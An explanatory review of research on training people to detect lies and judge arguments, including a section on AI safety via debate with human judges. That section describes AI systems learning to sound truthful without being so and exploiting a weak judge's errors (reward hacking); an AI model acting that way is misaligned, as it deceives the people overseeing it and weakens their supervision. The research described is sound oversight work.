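# Whether training and feedback improve lie detection and argument evaluation

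## What is being trained and how improvement is measured

Lie detection is the attempt to tell whether people are lying from what they say and how they behave while saying it. Most lie detection is done by one person judging another without a polygraph, and some institutions depend on it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pointed out that American courts bar both lie-detecting technology and deception experts. The courts leave jurors to judge a witness's honesty from cues such as demeanour. Psychologists have tested this ability in hundreds of experiments. Most people turned out to be bad at it, so psychologists have also tried to teach it.

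Argument evaluation, a related skill, means judging whether the reasons someone gives support the conclusion. It has mattered to artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers since 2018. Some of them want to supervise advanced AI systems by having two systems argue in front of a person, who then decides which is right. That plan requires people who can follow an argument without being fooled, so it matters whether training can produce them.

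### The standard lie-detection experiment

In the usual experiment, senders make statements, some true and some false, and judges decide which are which. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, describe the senders as typically college students, who might lie about an attitude or about something they saw or did. The experimenter films them and shows the clips to the judges. The experimenter knows the ground truth, meaning which statements are lies. Usually half the statements are lies, and a judge who flips a coin will score about 50%.

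In the typical lie-detection study that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, 41 judges each watched 16 senders, who each delivered one 52-second message. Most judges could both see and hear the sender. Few had seen the sender before, and few had any special incentive to judge correctly.

Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. They excluded studies in which the experimenter had trained the judges or taught them how to spot deception, so their result is a baseline for evaluating training. On average, people got 54% right, identifying 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, though fewer than one group in seven exceeded 60%, and nearly half of the variation between studies was sampling noise.

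Later research has found a similar figure. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, reanalysed an experiment in which 50 people served as both senders and judges. Each person answered eight short questions, on subjects such as a favourite holiday destination or a parent's job, and lied in about half of the answers. Of the 19,348 usable judgements, 55% were correct.

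### Truth bias and the two kinds of accuracy

The gap between 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies can be explained more simply by a tendency to call messages true than by a difference in skill at recognising the two. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's synthesis called about 57% of all messages true. A judge with no ability who called 57% of messages true at random would get 57% of the truths right and 43% of the lies, for an average of 50%. Adding a little real ability, worth about four and a half percentage points on each side, brings the scores to roughly 61% and 47%.

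Psychologists use the term truth bias for this tendency to judge most statements true, whether or not they are. It accounts for the split, while the small real ability to tell lies from truths accounts for the four points above chance. Truth bias isn't necessarily foolish, because lies don't usually make up half the statements people hear outside the laboratory.

Evaluating a training course requires lie accuracy (the share of lies that a judge calls lies) and truth accuracy (the share of truths that a judge calls truths) as well as the average. A course that only makes people more suspicious will raise lie accuracy and lower truth accuracy, so it will appear effective if its designers report only lie accuracy. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to recognise fewer of the truths (a correlation of −0.53). They attributed most of this trade-off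 to differences in the judges' suspicion rather than their skill.

Trainers should aim to improve discrimination, the ability to tell lies from truths, separate from any general tendency towards belief or suspicion. Statisticians measure it with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. When half the statements are lies, percentage correct is a decent substitute. The two measures were almost interchangeable across Bond and DePaulo's samples.

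### What an effect size means

Researchers usually report the result of training as an effect size, written g or d, rather than in percentage points. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained judges, divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individual scores vary). This lets researchers combine studies that used different tests. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 studies with control groups and found an average effect of 0.33, which they describe as small to medium.

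The practical gain from an effect of 0.33 depends on the length of the test. On a test of 16 messages, luck alone gives people's scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.33 would be a gain of four points, enough to take a group from 54% to about 58%. Luck evens out over a longer test, so scores vary less. In the experiment that Levine, Daiku and Masip reanalysed, the judges made nearly 400 judgements each and the standard deviation between them was only 3 points, so the same effect would be a gain of one percentage point. It's therefore worth converting effect sizes back to percentages wherever possible.

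Untrained people, for example, are right 54% of the time, four points above chance. Bond and DePaulo calculated that their ability to separate lies from truths has an effect size of about 0.40, larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists have studied. People reliably do better than chance, but 54% accuracy is still too low to rely on a person's judgment.

The choice of senders can also distort the score. In the same 50-person experiment, accuracy varied far more from sender to sender (a standard deviation of 8 points) than from judge to judge (3 points). People can look shifty when they are honest or sincere when they are lying. Levine, Daiku and Masip warn that an experiment with only a few senders can produce a result that other researchers cannot repeat, however many judges it has. In training studies, an apparent gain may likewise be specific to the few people on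 the tape.

### What counts as training, and three ways to test it

Much lie-detection training teaches cues. A cue is any feature of a speaker's behaviour or words that differs, or that people think differs, between lies and truths, such as a gesture, a change of pitch or the amount of detail in an account. Trainers may also, or instead, let trainees practise and give them feedback. With outcome feedback, the trainer says after each judgement only whether it was right. With cue feedback, the trainer also explains which cues mattered and how well the trainee used them.

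To find out whether any of this works, researchers use three designs.

The simplest valid design is the post-test with a control group. The researcher randomly assigns people to a trained or an untrained group, then tests everyone once. Because assignment is random, training is the likely reason if the trained group scores higher. Without a pre-test, however, the researcher can't tell how much any person improved. In a small study, the better judges may also have ended up in one group by chance.

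In the before-and-after design without a control group, the researcher tests one group, trains it and tests it again. This can show that performance changed, but not why. People may do better the second time because they have got used to the task, or because the second set of senders is easier to read, which is a real danger because senders vary so much. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a chapter in a university textbook, gives an example from studies of depression, in which patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 10 to 15% before receiving any treatment.

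The before-and-after design with a control group deals with this by testing both groups twice and comparing their gains. Suppose trained judges go from 54% to 60% and untrained judges from 54% to 58%. The estimated effect of training is then two percentage points, rather than the six that the design without a control group would give.

Including an untrained group can change a study's conclusion. Stanley and Webster (2019), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, randomly assigned about 150 older adults to learn facial cues, learn verbal cues or receive no training. The untrained group improved from the first test to the second, while the group that had learned facial cues got worse. Without the untrained group, Stanley and Webster would have seen the decline but underestimated how much the training hurt performance, because they would not have known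 that people improved without it.

None of the three designs alone shows whether a gain will last or spread; the researcher has to include that in the final test. Transfer means that a trained skill carries over to new speakers, topics or tasks. It is called near transfer if these resemble the ones in training (different students lying about the same film, for example) and far transfer if they don't. A police force that buys a course is relying on far transfer, whether or not anyone has tested for it.

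### Judging arguments, and judging debates between AI systems

The closest equivalent for argument evaluation is the standardised critical-thinking test. Test-takers read short passages and decide, for example, whether a conclusion follows, what an argument takes for granted, or which new fact would weaken it. The test's writers hold an answer key, so scoring works much as it does for lie detection. One large difference is that a well-made test question contains everything a reader needs to answer it, whereas a 52-second clip of a stranger may not contain any sign that the person is lying.

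Debates between AI systems fall somewhere between the two. Developers train these systems partly by having people rate their answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the system will learn to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. To address this problem, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two systems argue for different answers and that a human judge pick the system that gave the most true and useful information.

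Their example is about choosing a holiday, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a slightly different version of it. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first says Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, so Alaska looks better. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so Bali wins. The judge hadn't thought of the passport or known about the faster service, but could follow both points once the systems had raised them. Debate is attractive because a person may be able to check an argument that they could never have come up with.

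Debate depends heavily on the judge because developers would train the systems to win, and winning means persuading the judge. If the judge falls for a certain kind of bad argument, training will produce more arguments of that kind. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier that would make good judges better and might make weak ones worse. They suspected that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they called this only an intuition and did not know whether people are above it. They therefore suggested that researchers look for, or train, "superjudges". Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported related evidence from AI judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. With a weaker judge, the system in training learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, although an extra round of debate could make up for this.

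Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, but researchers need to know the answer to measure how well a person judges a debate. Irving and Askell's solution was to start with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues did this with science-fiction stories. Two debaters (in most cases people standing in for AI systems) had read the story, and one argued for the correct answer to a question about it while the other argued for an incorrect one. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. After each debate, the researchers showed the judge the correct answer, which is outcome feedback in the sense used above. For comparison, they used consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

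One debater is defending something false, but researchers try to make the judge rely on the arguments rather than on signs of lying. An honest person might win a debate because the liar hesitates or sounds nervous, and Irving and Askell note that such signs may not exist when the debaters are machines. They recommend showing judges a written transcript. Michael and colleagues also withheld each debater's text until both had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write.

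Researchers sometimes score the same judge before and after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, had them read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and asked again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who dealt with a single AI consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These results measure how much a debate helps an untrained person with the question being debated. They don't show that anyone became a better judge. To test that, researchers would have to train some judges and not others, then compare the two groups on debates neither had seen.

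### Three views

People who think lie detection can be taught believe that judges do badly because they rely on the wrong cues, and that a good course can point them to better ones. Others think the evidence limits accuracy, because liars give away so little that even a perfectly trained observer would not get far above 54%. Someone who takes this second view can still believe that argument evaluation can be taught, because the flaws in a bad argument are on the page for a trained reader to find.

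## The case that lie detection can be taught

Trainers begin with the fact that most people look for the wrong signs. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, gave 246 people a list of 17 verbal content cues, which are features of what a speaker says rather than of the face, body or voice, and asked whether liars show each cue more than truth-tellers, less, or about as much. On average, people got five or six of the 17 right. Only 35% knew that liars tend to give less detail, while 37% thought that liars give more.

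Three meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many experiments, have found that people trained to detect lies are more accurate on average than untrained people.

### Three meta-analyses

Frank and Feeley published the first meta-analysis of lie detection training in 2003. Across 20 comparisons of trained and untrained judges from 11 published studies, they found an average correlation of 0.20 between training and accuracy, equivalent to an effect size of 0.41. In 2012, Driskell estimated an effect size of 0.50 from 16 published studies. In 2016, Hauch and colleagues estimated a smaller effect of 0.331, with an uncertainty range of 0.26 to 0.40, from 30 studies with 3,614 participants.

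Hauch and colleagues think the earlier estimates were too high, partly because of how the meta-analyses by Frank and Feeley and by Driskell handled control groups. An experimenter might teach one group about faces, another about voices and a third about words, then compare all three with the same untrained group. The earlier meta-analyses treated these comparisons as three separate experiments. If the untrained group happened to do badly, all three courses would look good, and the same chance result would be counted three times in the average. Hauch and colleagues averaged the results within each study, so that each study counted once.

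Driskell had also missed 13 relevant studies, some of them unpublished. When Hauch and colleagues pooled those 13 alone, the effect was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The missing studies probably explain most of the drop. Averaging 16 studies at 0.50 with 13 at 0.08 gives about 0.31, which is close to what Hauch and colleagues found. By contrast, when Driskell merged the comparisons within each study, the estimate rose slightly, to 0.54.

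Unpublished studies matter because researchers are less likely to submit disappointing results, and journals are less likely to print them. In Hauch's collection, the published studies had an average effect of 0.371 and the unpublished ones 0.202. A statistical adjustment for studies that might still be missing lowered the overall average effect only a little, to 0.312. The effect of training therefore seems real, though smaller than it looked in 2012.

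The effect of training also varied far more between studies than chance would produce. Training helped in 20 of the 30 studies and hurt in the other 10, with effects ranging from −0.67 to 1.42. The judges were students in 25 of the 29 studies that reported an occupation, so police officers and other professionals contributed little to the average.

### What the average gain is worth

The judges in these studies assessed about 20 statements each. If every untrained judge has the same 54% chance of being right each time, so that scores differ only by luck, the standard deviation of their scores is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 20, or about 11 percentage points. An effect of 0.331 would then be just under 4 points, or less than one extra correct judgement in 20. That is about the same as on a test of 16 messages.

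If judges also differ in skill, their scores will spread out more, and the same effect will mean a larger gain in points. But the differences in skill would have to be very large for an effect of 0.331 to produce a gain that a court or a police force would notice.

### Which courses do better

Trainers can fairly object that this average includes bad courses. Hauch and colleagues sorted the studies by what the trainer taught and found an average effect of 0.653 in seven studies of training in verbal content cues, and 0.276 in ten studies of training in cues from the face, body and voice. On a test of 20 statements, verbal training would raise a group's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, to about 61%, and training in the other cues would raise it by about 3. Feedback alone had a smaller effect than either kind of training.

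Longer training also worked better. Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes had no effect, while sessions of 21 to 60 minutes had an effect of 0.39 and those of one to three hours had an effect of 0.49. However, only 14 studies reported how long the training took, and only three of those used training longer than an hour.

The format of the training mattered. Written instructions worked well on their own (0.47), and adding a lecture or video made no real difference (0.44). Lectures and videos without written material had no effect. Hauch and colleagues suggest that people benefit from rereading the material at their own pace. Courses with practice examples did no better than courses without them, and having a trainer in the room made no clear difference.

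Judges also gained about twice as much (0.45 against 0.22) when they knew beforehand what share of the statements were lies, which a detective doesn't know.

These comparisons are all between studies that differed in several ways. For instance, one research group produced four of the seven studies of verbal training, so some of the apparent advantage of teaching verbal cues could come from that group's methods or choice of speakers.

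### What verbal training teaches

Verbal training is based on a 1967 proposal by the psychologist Udo Undeutsch that accounts of real experiences differ in quality and quantity from invented ones. Other researchers later turned this into a checklist of 19 criteria, known as criteria-based content analysis. An account scores higher if it has a logical structure and plenty of detail, or if the speaker makes unprompted corrections and admits forgetting things.

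Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, attribute these differences to what the speakers want. Truth-tellers want the interviewer to know what they know, so they are willing to tell everything. Liars want to keep the interviewer from finding out what they know, and prefer to keep their stories simple.

The total amount of detail has the best record of the cues researchers have often studied. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, give the typical gap between truthful and false accounts as 0.55 standard deviations. That is large for this field, but the two kinds of account still overlap a great deal. If detail follows a bell curve in both, a judge who measured it perfectly and used the best cutoff would be right about 61% of the time. Judges could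 do better by combining cues, although a sceptical review, *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, puts the theoretical limit at 70%.

Santarcangelo, Cribbie and Ebesu Hubbard (2004), in *Improving Accuracy of Veracity Judgment Through Cue Training*, compared different kinds of training using the same speakers, which makes the comparison fairer than Hauch's. They showed 97 students a 45-minute tape of 60 people, half of them lying. Before watching, three groups each studied a different sheet explaining four cues, while the experimenter read it aloud and answered questions. One sheet covered visible behaviour, such as hand gestures and shifts in posture. Another covered the voice, including pauses and speech errors. The third group, the verbal group, learned to ask whether a statement was plausible, concrete, consistent and clear. A fourth group had no training.

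The untrained students judged an average of 38.8 of the 60 speakers correctly (65%). The group taught about visible behaviour and the group taught about the voice each averaged 40.4 (67%), and the verbal group averaged 42.9 (72%). Only the verbal group was clearly better than the untrained one, and nearly all of its improvement was on truths. A gain of 7 points is good for training that consisted of one sheet of paper. But the untrained students were already 11 points above the usual 54%, so these speakers must have been unusually easy to read.

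The verbal group's advantage was about 0.86 standard deviations. Luck alone would have spread the untrained students' scores by 6 percentage points, but the actual spread was 9. Because luck was not the only source of variation, the advantage equals more percentage points than the conversion used above would give.

The results of other verbal training have ranged from large gains to declines in accuracy. *Training in assessment criteria indicative of deception to improve credibility judgments* (Colwell, Hiscock-Anisman and colleagues, 2009) reported the largest effect in Hauch's collection of verbal studies, 1.165, after people were taught a system for telling honest transcripts from deceptive ones. *The effects of training professional groups and lay persons* (Akehurst, Bull and colleagues, 2004) found no significant improvement in any of the three groups trained. Social workers' accuracy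 rose from 72% to 77% and students' from 56% to 61%, while police officers' fell from 66% to 55%. The police officers were also the most confident group, whether or not they were right.

Training can readily change what people look for, but they have difficulty using a new cue well enough to make better judgements. Before training, 75% of the older adults in Stanley and Webster's verbal group mentioned eye movements as a reason for their judgements, and afterwards only 30% did. More of them also mentioned details and context after training.

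*Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* (Deeb, Vrij and colleagues, 2024) shows how teaching people a cue can fail to improve their lie detection. The cue was complications, which are things that make a situation more difficult than it needed to be, such as a blocked road or a queue in a shop. Truth-tellers mention more of them than liars do. Deeb and colleagues taught 38 people to recognise complications and gave them 12 practice transcripts with answer keys. In a test afterwards, the trainees found two-thirds of the complications. They and 49 untrained people then each judged ten new transcripts. The trained judges looked for complications but didn't identify them accurately, and they were no better than the untrained judges at telling truths from lies. Deeb and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short.

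Knowing the right cues doesn't seem to be enough either. In the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, people who knew more about valid cues gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true statements, but not lower ratings to false ones.

### A rule with one cue

One response is to teach fewer cues. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed that judges use only the best cue available. They point out that long checklists have to include weak cues, and that people struggle to combine conflicting cues into a single verdict. One such checklist has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States spent $900 million on a programme that taught airport staff to watch for 92 cues.

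They chose detail as the cue and told judges to consider how fully a statement described people, places, actions, objects, events and their timing, and how complete, concrete or striking it seemed. In some experiments, other judges rated how verifiable a statement was, for example whether it mentioned a witness or a card payment that someone could check.

In the second and third of nine studies by Verschuere and colleagues, judges read students' handwritten accounts of what they had been doing on campus for the previous 15 minutes. Half of the students had actually staged the theft of an exam and were lying. Judges who rated truthfulness using whatever cues they liked gave honest and false accounts almost the same average score (27 and 25, on a scale from −100 to 100). Judges who rated only detail gave honest accounts an average of 37 and false ones 15.

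The researchers then averaged the ratings for each account and used a cut-off from one study to classify the accounts in the other. Detail ratings classified 65% to 67% of accounts correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for truthfulness ratings. These figures pool many judges' ratings, so a single judge would probably do worse.

The rule also worked when judges knew that the purpose was to catch liars, so they didn't automatically go back to relying on old beliefs about shifty behaviour. Its success depended on choosing a good cue. In a video study, ratings of detail clearly separated truths from lies, while ratings of how much the speaker looked away barely did.

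In a test closer to real use, four interviewers questioned 44 people and scored each account for detail from 0 to 10 during the interview. They judged an account true if it scored six or more. They correctly judged 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. That is impressive for such a simple rule, but there was no comparison group of interviewers without the rule, and with only 44 interviews, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

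In the last two studies, one group of judges rated only detail, while the other also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory. The judges who rated only detail were more accurate both times, by 59% to 54% and then by 66% to 59%.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 people. Judges who had one cue and a fixed cut-off for turning their rating into a verdict got 67% right, almost exactly as before. But judges with four cues got 64%, so the advantage of using one cue shrank from 7 points to 3. Judges who had one cue and no fixed cut-off got 62%, slightly less than those with four cues. The cut-off may therefore help as much as ignoring the other cues does.

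The more important result for the trainers is that all three groups scored above 60%. Zickfeld and Elbæk had no uninstructed group, so their experiment can't show how much of this accuracy came from the instructions. The choice of statements can also make a large difference to accuracy. In one set of transcripts that Verschuere and colleagues used, the truthful interviews contained an average of 38 details and the false ones 26. That gap of 0.96 standard deviations is nearly twice the typical one and would let a perfect judge of detail reach about 68%.

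The rule applies less widely than its simplicity suggests. Verschuere and colleagues tested it on accounts of past events that honest people were able and willing to describe in detail. They told the liars to lie, and they warn that people with more at stake might pad their stories. Deeb and colleagues add that some honest people are less talkative, and that a liar who knows the rule can defeat it just by talking more.

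### Better questions and simple scoring

Training works best when the interviewer makes lying harder. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, used transcripts from an earlier experiment with 48 suspects. Half of the suspects had staged a crime. The other half had done four innocent tasks, and all 48 claimed to have done them. Before the interview, the guilty suspects could ask the experimenter about the tasks to prepare an alibi.

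The interviewer asked 16 specific questions, including minor ones such as how many chairs were in a room, and demanded quick answers. A week later, without warning, the suspects had to answer the same questions again. This made it difficult for liars to prepare a story and repeat it, as they usually do. When they couldn't remember or invent an answer in time, they tended to be evasive, for example by replying "I don't remember".

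Masip and colleagues gave these transcripts to 475 students and 142 Spanish police officers, who each judged 12 suspects. Some calculated the percentage of evasive answers and compared it with a cut-off. Others counted how often the suspect gave the same answer in both interviews. A third group used a combined score, which counted an answer as a sign of honesty only if the suspect gave it both times and it contained real information. This group was told to call the suspect a liar if fewer than 73% of the answers met both conditions. Another group received no instructions.

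| What judges used | Students | Police officers |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both interviews | 65% | 60% |
| No instructions | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Combined score | 88% | 93% |

The combined score raised accuracy by 12 points among students and 16 among police officers, several times the average gain in Hauch's meta-analysis. But a poor rule can be worse than none. Judges who relied only on consistency did worse than judges with no instructions, probably in part because liars can stay consistent by repeating "I don't remember."

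Even so, the instructions account for less than half of the gap between 54% and 93%. Readers with no instructions were already right about three-quarters of the time, and when Masip and colleagues asked the students among them for their reasons, 90% mentioned consistency between the two interviews. Having both interviews side by side on one page must have helped, since the interviewers, who each saw a suspect only once, were right 54% of the time.

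Masip and colleagues had also derived the cut-offs from these same 48 suspects, so the cut-offs fit them well. The scores might well be lower with new suspects or different questions. And the judges were following a scoring procedure, which is useful if a police force can adopt the whole procedure but isn't the same as becoming a better judge of liars in general.

Some police training teaches officers what psychologists call the cognitive approach, in which the interviewer makes the interview more mentally demanding for the suspect, asks questions the suspect won't have prepared for, and encourages the suspect to say more. *The evolution of research of investigative interviewing to detect deception*, a conference page from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, cites a study in which trained detectives classified 74% of mock suspects correctly, compared with 59% for untrained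 detectives.

Evaluations of these courses can be very small. For *Train the trainers*, a workshop led by a retired detective, researchers tested 27 detectives before the training and 23 different ones after it, and each detective interviewed one suspect. In groups this small, one lucky guess changes the accuracy rate by about four percentage points. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put accuracy under the cognitive approach at 60%, or 55% after correction for publication bias. The corrected figure is about the same as the accuracy of untrained judges.

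## The case that the limit lies in the evidence and not in the judge

People may do badly at lie detection because liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike for any training to help much. Another possibility is that people judge badly for reasons that training could fix. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* lists several such reasons, which Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, suggested in 2001. One is that people get too little feedback when they are wrong.

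Hartwig and Bond compared these two explanations in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* and concluded that the main problem is the evidence.

### The lens model

They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in 1952. It describes how people judge something they can't observe directly, as when a doctor infers from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. In lie detection, the speaker is on one side of the lens and the judge is on the other, with the cues between them.

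Each cue has two correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. Its correlation with lying measures how valid the cue is, and its correlation with judges' verdicts measures how much judges use it. For the amount of detail in a statement, the correlation with lying is −0.20, because liars give somewhat less detail. The correlation with verdicts is −0.37, because judges tend to disbelieve people who give little detail. So judges already use this cue in the right direction, and if anything they rely on it too much.

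Researchers get the second correlation by working out what the speakers whom judges disbelieved had in common, without asking the judges. This matters because much of the evidence that people look for the wrong signs comes from asking them. In a survey of 58 countries, gaze was the sign people named most often in 51. Yet when Hartwig and Bond pooled studies of actual verdicts, eye contact had only a weak correlation with being disbelieved (−0.15). Judges were much more likely to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), or whose stories were implausible. People don't seem to know which signs they rely on, and those signs are better than the ones they report.

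Hartwig and Bond then found that, across 57 cues, the ones more strongly linked to lying also tended to be more strongly linked to disbelief (a correlation of 0.59). When they used only the 25 sets of speakers for which researchers had measured both links in the same study, the correlation was 0.72. They found no cue that judges interpreted in the wrong direction. Judges usually erred by exaggerating a cue's link to lying, since the average cue had a correlation of about 0.09 with lying and 0.25 with being called a liar.

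### Why weak cues cap accuracy

Judges take in many cues at once, so the last step was to combine them. Given enough speakers, a researcher can fit one equation that predicts from the cues who is lying, and another that predicts from the same cues whom the judges will call a liar. Accuracy is then the product of three numbers:

*r*(accuracy) = *R*(lying) × *R*(verdicts) × *G*

Here *r*(accuracy) is the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the truth. *R*(lying) is how well the cues predict lying, and *R*(verdicts) is how well they predict the verdicts. *G* is how closely the two sets of predictions agree, which shows whether judges weigh the cues as they should. For lie detection, Hartwig and Bond arrived at

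0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

If a course taught judges to weigh every cue perfectly, *G* would rise from 0.93 to 1, and accuracy would rise from 0.21 to 0.23 (0.36 × 0.63 × 1). If lies and truths both follow a bell curve, that is a gain of less than one percentage point in correct verdicts. If the judges also became perfectly consistent, *R*(verdicts) would be 1 and accuracy would reach 0.36, or about 65% correct, which is the most these cues allow.

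Hartwig and Bond compared these figures with an earlier review of 249 lens-model studies on other subjects.

| | Judging lies | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| How well cues predict the truth | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How well cues predict the verdicts | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Match between the two | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.21 | 0.56 |

People judging whether someone is lying seem to weigh their cues better than people making other judgements, but they are far less accurate, mainly because their cues are so poor.

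The 0.93 is the least certain number in the equation. Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure it directly, so they divided 0.21 by the product of the other two numbers. This is valid only if the errors of the two equations are unrelated. In other fields these errors are slightly correlated, and if the same is true of lie detection, the match would be between 0.73 and 0.86. At 0.73, perfect weighing of cues could raise accuracy from 0.21 to about 0.27, a gain of two or three percentage points, which is still small but more than Hartwig and Bond's headline figure allows.

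The correlation between valid cues and the cues judges used also varied widely around the average, from −0.68 to 0.97 across the 25 sets of speakers. The judges in the study by Verschuere and colleagues could barely separate true accounts from false ones until they rated only detail, so they must have been relying on something worse than detail before. Training in cues could help in such cases.

The middle number, 0.63, leaves more room for improvement. Hartwig and Bond attribute the shortfall to judges using cues unreliably. If they are right, a fixed scoring rule should help more than a lecture on how liars behave, which fits the gains Zickfeld and Elbæk got from a cut-off. But part of the shortfall may come from judges responding to things that no researcher measured.

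### How weak the cues are

*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) compares four meta-analyses of individual cues. Of the 26 cues that researchers had studied at least ten times by 2003, only eight differed reliably between lies and truths, and none by more than 0.30 standard deviations. A judge who measured a cue of that strength perfectly and used nothing else would be right about 56% of the time. Eye contact, smiling and hand movements showed practically no difference.

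One of the two strongest cues was the amount of detail, with an effect size of 0.30. Vrij, Palena and colleagues estimated it at 0.55, so the case for teaching verbal cues depends partly on which estimate is right.

Levine also noticed that the estimated effects of cues shrink as researchers collect more data. The first of the four meta-analyses, from 1981, found a very large effect of 2.26 for liars' higher voices, but by 2003 the estimate was 0.21. The estimate for wider pupils fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Hand movements had an effect of 0.38 in a 2007 review of five studies, but zero in the 2003 review, which covered 29. Some shrinkage is normal when early studies are small and journals prefer striking results. Levine thinks there is another cause, which became apparent when Levine and colleagues tried to teach people cues and the training went wrong.

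### Courses with nothing in them

People who have just taken a course may do better only because they pay closer attention or try harder. To separate this effect from that of the course's content, researchers give another group bogus training, a placebo that looks like a real course but teaches nothing valid.

Levine and colleagues ran a series of these experiments in 2005. In the first, one group learned four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, a second, the bogus-training group, learned four that the research had found irrelevant, and a third learned nothing. The bogus-training group did better than the untrained group, and the group taught the real cues did worst. The bogus-training group's lead did not reappear in a second experiment.

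To find out what had happened, the researchers measured the cues on the tape, which showed two people each telling four truths and four lies. Three of the four "valid" cues distinguished lies from truths, but in the opposite direction from the one in the literature. The two speakers also differed from each other much more than either differed between lying and telling the truth. Levine concludes that cues are real but vary by speaker and situation. A cue that indicates lying in one case may indicate honesty in another, so the differences cancel out as studies accumulate.

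In the last experiment, the researchers taught judges the cues that had worked on their own tape. Untrained judges got 50% right, judges with bogus training 56%, and judges with the real cues 58%. Even though the cues were chosen to fit these speakers, teaching them raised accuracy only two points more than bogus training did. The tape had only two speakers, so these results are a poor guide to what would happen with others. Hauch and colleagues pooled the studies of bogus training and bogus feedback and found an average effect of 0.153, which could not be distinguished from zero, so it is uncertain how much of the average gain from real training (0.331) comes from taking a course of any kind.

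### Training people to read faces

Results from bogus training have most weakened the idea that facial expressions reveal lies. Ekman argued that when people try to hide strong emotions, the feelings show in micro-expressions, which cross the whole face in less than half a second. His Micro Expression Training Tool teaches people to spot them by flashing an emotional face for a tenth of a second between two neutral views of the same person and asking the trainee to name the emotion.

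Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 people to this tool, a bogus course or no training, then had each person judge five videos. The tool group did no better than the other two, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. But with only five videos per person and about 30 people per group, a study like this would often miss a gain of 10 percentage points.

Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues (2020), in *Veracity judgement, not accuracy*, first tested whether people who are good at reading faces are also good at catching liars. Forty-one people watched 20 videos of travellers describing holidays, half of them invented. They also took tests of recognising micro-expressions and subtle expressions, which are faint or partial signs of an emotion that someone is holding back. They named 65% of the micro-expressions correctly, when guessing would have given 14%. But their skill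 at this was unrelated to their accuracy in judging the travellers, which averaged 55%. More empathic people were somewhat worse at judging the videos, perhaps because they took feigned emotions to be real.

In a second experiment, 106 people received training in both kinds of expression, a bogus course or no training. The bogus course showed neutral faces, but the researchers said it would teach people to spot subtle signs of deception. Everyone then judged 40 videos, half of which were the holiday stories. In the other half, the speakers had just watched either a surgical operation or pleasant Hawaiian scenery, and the liars described the other film. Someone lying about the operation had to hide disgust while talking about beaches, so reading emotions ought to help most with these lies. Zloteanu and colleagues found that training made no difference with any of the videos. With 40 judgements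 per person, they would probably have detected a gain of five or six points.

### People hardly differ in skill

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges barely differ in their ability to detect lies, and that the best scores were no higher than chance would produce. If some people were naturally good at lie detection, trainers could study what they do and teach it to others.

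A judge can score well by chance alone. In the typical study from their earlier review, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages. If every judge had a 54% chance of being right about each message, the luckiest would still get about 13 right, or 81%. An employer who tested a whole department this way would find an apparent expert, whose score would fall towards 54% on the next test. Police officers and others who judge honesty for a living have done no better than other people.

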